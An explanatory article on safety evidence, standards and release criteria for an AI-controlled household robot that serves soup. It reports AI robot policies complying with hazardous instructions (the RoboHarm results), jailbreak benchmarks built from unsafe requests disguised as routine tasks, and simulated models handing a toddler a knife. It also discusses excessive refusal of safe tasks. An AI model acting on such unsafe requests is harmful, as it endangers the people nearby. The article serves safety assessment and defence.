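| R1, ten minutes | Task plan and gas valve | Model checking, with an arm that the filter may stop | Formal for the plan, statistical for the valve | The valve closes on time | The valve tests itself before each lighting and has its own timer |
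| R2 | Route | Search on a map without the wet hallway | Formal | The map is current and the robot follows the route | A monitor compares position with route, and a camera looks for wet floors |
| R3 | Movement | Safety filter | Formal | Distance is off by at most 0.05 m, and the arm brakes as modelled | A laser scanner must agree with the camera, and old readings stop the arm |
| R4 | Trials | 300 deliveries without a spill | Statistical | Bowls, floors and fill levels resemble those in the trials | The robot weighs the bowl and refuses to carry one that is too full |

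Most of these checks should run before the robot lights the stove, when refusing the task costs the owner only a meal.

An assessor can find weak points by assuming that all the evidence in a row is correct and looking for a way somebody could still get hurt. In the R3 row, the filter may keep the gripper 0.30 m away as proved, but by Huang and colleagues' minimum-distance formula, an owner who leans in at 0.5 m/s needs 0.475 m, so the 0.30 m rule is too weak. In the R4 row, 300 clean runs are still consistent with about one spill a month. The owner might accept that rate for lukewarm soup, but not for soup hot enough to scald.

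### What standards and law require

| Document | Status | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Published | The robot, its installation and its protective functions |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024, AI and functional safety | Published as guidance | AI inside or alongside a protective function |
| ISO 13482, service robots | 2014 edition published; new edition in final approval in September 2026 | Hazards of the whole robot and its protective functions |
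| ISO 25785-1, industrial robots that balance actively, including two-legged ones | Unpublished in September 2026, with no date announced | Safety of the robot as a machine |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Applies from 20 January 2027 | The whole machine, including learned safety components |

None of these documents prescribes a method for checking a task plan or proving a property of a VLA. A manufacturer can still use such checks and proofs as evidence that it has assessed and reduced the risks.

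ISO 10218 now includes the contact limits for robots that share a workspace with people, which ISO first published in 2016 as ISO/TS 15066. The limits vary by body part. The 2016 document allows a sustained force of 140 N on the chest but only 65 N on the face. In a brief impact, the chest limit doubles. The document also limits pressure, since a sharp edge can injure at low force. For the soup robot, a force limit would be a backup to R3, which is meant to prevent contact, but neither would protect people from hot soup.

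The soup robot is not an industrial robot, so ISO 13482 fits it better. *Robots humanoïdes* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026) explains that the rules depend on how a company uses a robot, not on what it looks like, so the same humanoid may fall under different standards on a production line and in a care home. The article also reports that the delays to the EU's AI Act do not postpone the Machinery Regulation, so the regulation will apply before the ISO standards for walking humanoids are ready. China is also still writing its standards, and a draft guideline from August sets 2028 as the target (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

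The EU regulation requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". That phrase could be read to include or exclude a network that stops learning before release. The regulation excludes household appliances that fall under certain other EU rules, so the soup robot's manufacturer would first have to determine which law applies.

### Whether AI may carry a safety function

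Engineers disagree about whether a learned system may be responsible for a protective function, such as stopping a robot arm when somebody comes close. Michael Bearman argues against this in *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026). On this view, a conventional safety layer must work independently of the AI and be able to overrule it.

The best argument for this position is the amount of testing a neural network would need. A common reliability target for robots' protective functions, performance level d in ISO 13849-1, requires a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours. For a simple circuit, engineers can calculate this rate from the known failure rates of its parts. For a neural network they would need trials, and showing the same rate with 95% confidence takes about three million hours without a dangerous failure. That is roughly 340 years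 for one robot, or a year for 340 robots if nobody updates the network in the meantime.

Engineers also cannot rely on a model to refuse dangerous requests. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the RoboHarm benchmark, in which three AI policies controlled real two-armed robots and received five kinds of hazardous instruction. The policies explicitly refused in 22 of 300 trials, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task.

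A conventional safety layer cannot recognise most household hazards. A laser scanner can measure the distance to an object but cannot tell a toddler from a chair, or hot soup from cold. If only certified sensors may perform safety functions, the robot has no safeguard against these hazards, and even an imperfect learned detector could prevent some injuries. ISO/IEC TR 5469 discusses both AI that performs a safety function and conventional functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, so it does not rule out such detectors.

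For R3, the argument for a conventional layer seems much stronger, because scanners and speed limits already exist. A learned detector can make the robot stop earlier but should not be able to reduce the minimum distance. For a hazard that only a learned system can recognise, the safety case can include the detector, but only at the failure rate its trials support.

### What Google DeepMind's safety evidence supports

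Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational layers of safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the others should cover. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes models that reason about safety before acting and trigger lower-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. The robot's builder has to supply some of the safeguards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the model card for a small VLA, recommends adding a reasoning model above it, and controllers and "hardware-specific functional safety mechanisms" below it.

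The company mainly tests the semantic layer, using its ASIMOV benchmarks. ASIMOV-2.0, from 2025, tests whether a model can judge the risk of injury in a described scene, follow the physical limits of a particular robot body, and spot developing dangers in video. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, every major model tested violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to combine the robot's limits, physics and images. Those models, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now more than a year old.

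ASIMOV-Agentic followed in July 2026. It measures whether a planner will refuse unsafe tool calls, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). The third benchmark, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, tests resistance to unsafe requests disguised as routine tasks. It came out on 10 November with a new VLA, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as an advance in both safety and dexterity. The company also reported 99.5% jailbreak resistance for Gemini 4 Argon and 82% for the robot planner Gemini Robotics ER 2, but it did not identify the 99.5% as a score on the new benchmark (EconoTimes, 2026, *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*).

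Good results on these tests would support the claim that the soup robot's planner rarely proposes something dangerous, but they would not establish an upper bound on how often the gripper comes too close or the bowl spills. *ARC* makes a similar point about certification, since ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model and cannot establish what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

Text-only tests are even weaker evidence. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five current Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always safe when they answered in text, but often failed when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so 30% is not an estimate of the failure rate in ordinary use.

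*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), part of the company's evidence, reports that the planner stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear, but it does not state how often this was tried. It also reports an average error of 0.96 seconds in finding the moment of a key event, such as when to stop pouring. If the soup robot pours 100 ml a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late would add almost 100 ml to the bowl.

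Google DeepMind does not offer these models as certified safeguards. It describes a similar stopping feature in Gemini Robotics 1.5 as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), it also forbids using the planner for safety-critical work where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury or property damage, which appears to exclude a robot that lights a stove.

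### What to repeat after a change

| Change | Evidence that no longer holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Planner model | Rates of dangerous plans, thresholds for asking the owner | Planner tests and calibration |
| VLA or single skill | The skill's contract and failure rate, the alarm threshold | Trials of the skill and of whole tasks that use it |
| Gripper | Shape and braking in the filter's model, time to turn the knob, spill rate | The filter's proof, and trials for R1, R3 and R4 |
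| Map | The route check for R2 | The route search, automatically at every update |
| Site | Hazard list, camera accuracy, mix of conditions | Hazard analysis, perception tests, and trials with people present |

The plan checker and the filter's proof remain valid when the planner or VLA is replaced, as long as every new plan still goes through the checker and the arm and sensors stay the same.

A robot's body can greatly affect how well the same base model performs. After Google DeepMind adapted On-Device 2 to two robots it had not seen before, the model reached a success rate of 75.6% on one and 53.3% on the other, though the tasks may have differed too. The company evaluated the model mainly on standing two-armed robots, and the model card does not cover the risks of mobile platforms. The soup robot has one arm and drives around, so its manufacturer would need new evidence for both the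 single arm and the driving.

Developers can now adapt a model faster than they can retest it. Parada reports that adapting a model typically takes fewer than 200 examples, whereas showing that its spill rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a spill.

Testing at the site matters because simulations can miss how real people affect a robot's performance. *LEASH* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by general-purpose AI models, describes a "Human-Presence Gap" in which robots that worked smoothly in simulated scenes struggled to balance their task against cooperation when real people were present.

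Under the EU regulation, a company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A physical or digital change counts as substantial if the original manufacturer did not plan for it, it creates or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures.

### Findings that should stop a release

The engineer should set the limits before testing and state them per year of use. A percentage on its own can mislead. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. Any of these findings should stop the release until somebody has resolved it:

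- The checker returns a counterexample, or no verdict, for a plan that the robot could carry out.
- A proof depends on an assumption that nobody has tested.
- The filter can stop the arm while a hazard continues, and the robot has no fallback.
- The upper bound on a violation rate is above the limit, even if the observed rate is below it.
- A trial causes serious harm or damage that the safety case does not explain.
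- The evidence comes from a different software version, robot or site, and nobody has shown that it carries over.

A high success rate should not outweigh any of them. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks simulated runs against temporal-logic rules. It found that policies with over 90% success on tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28% of runs, as cited in *When the World Is the Test Suite*. Even a result with no violations would leave R3 and R4 open, because the benchmark does not cover distance from people or spilled liquids.

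Refusing safe tasks is a reason to stop the release only if the robot does it so often that the owner starts looking for a way to switch the checker off.

By these criteria, the soup robot is not ready, because the 0.30 m limit assumes that the owner sits still. Raising the limit to 0.525 m, which includes 0.05 m for measurement error, could leave the robot unable to reach a side table next to the owner's chair. The engineer could instead limit the gripper to 0.10 m/s near people. The same formula gives about 0.24 m at that speed, or 0.29 m with the measurement error, so 0.30 m is just enough. The slower arm will hold the bowl in the air for longer, so the trials for setting it down have to start again.
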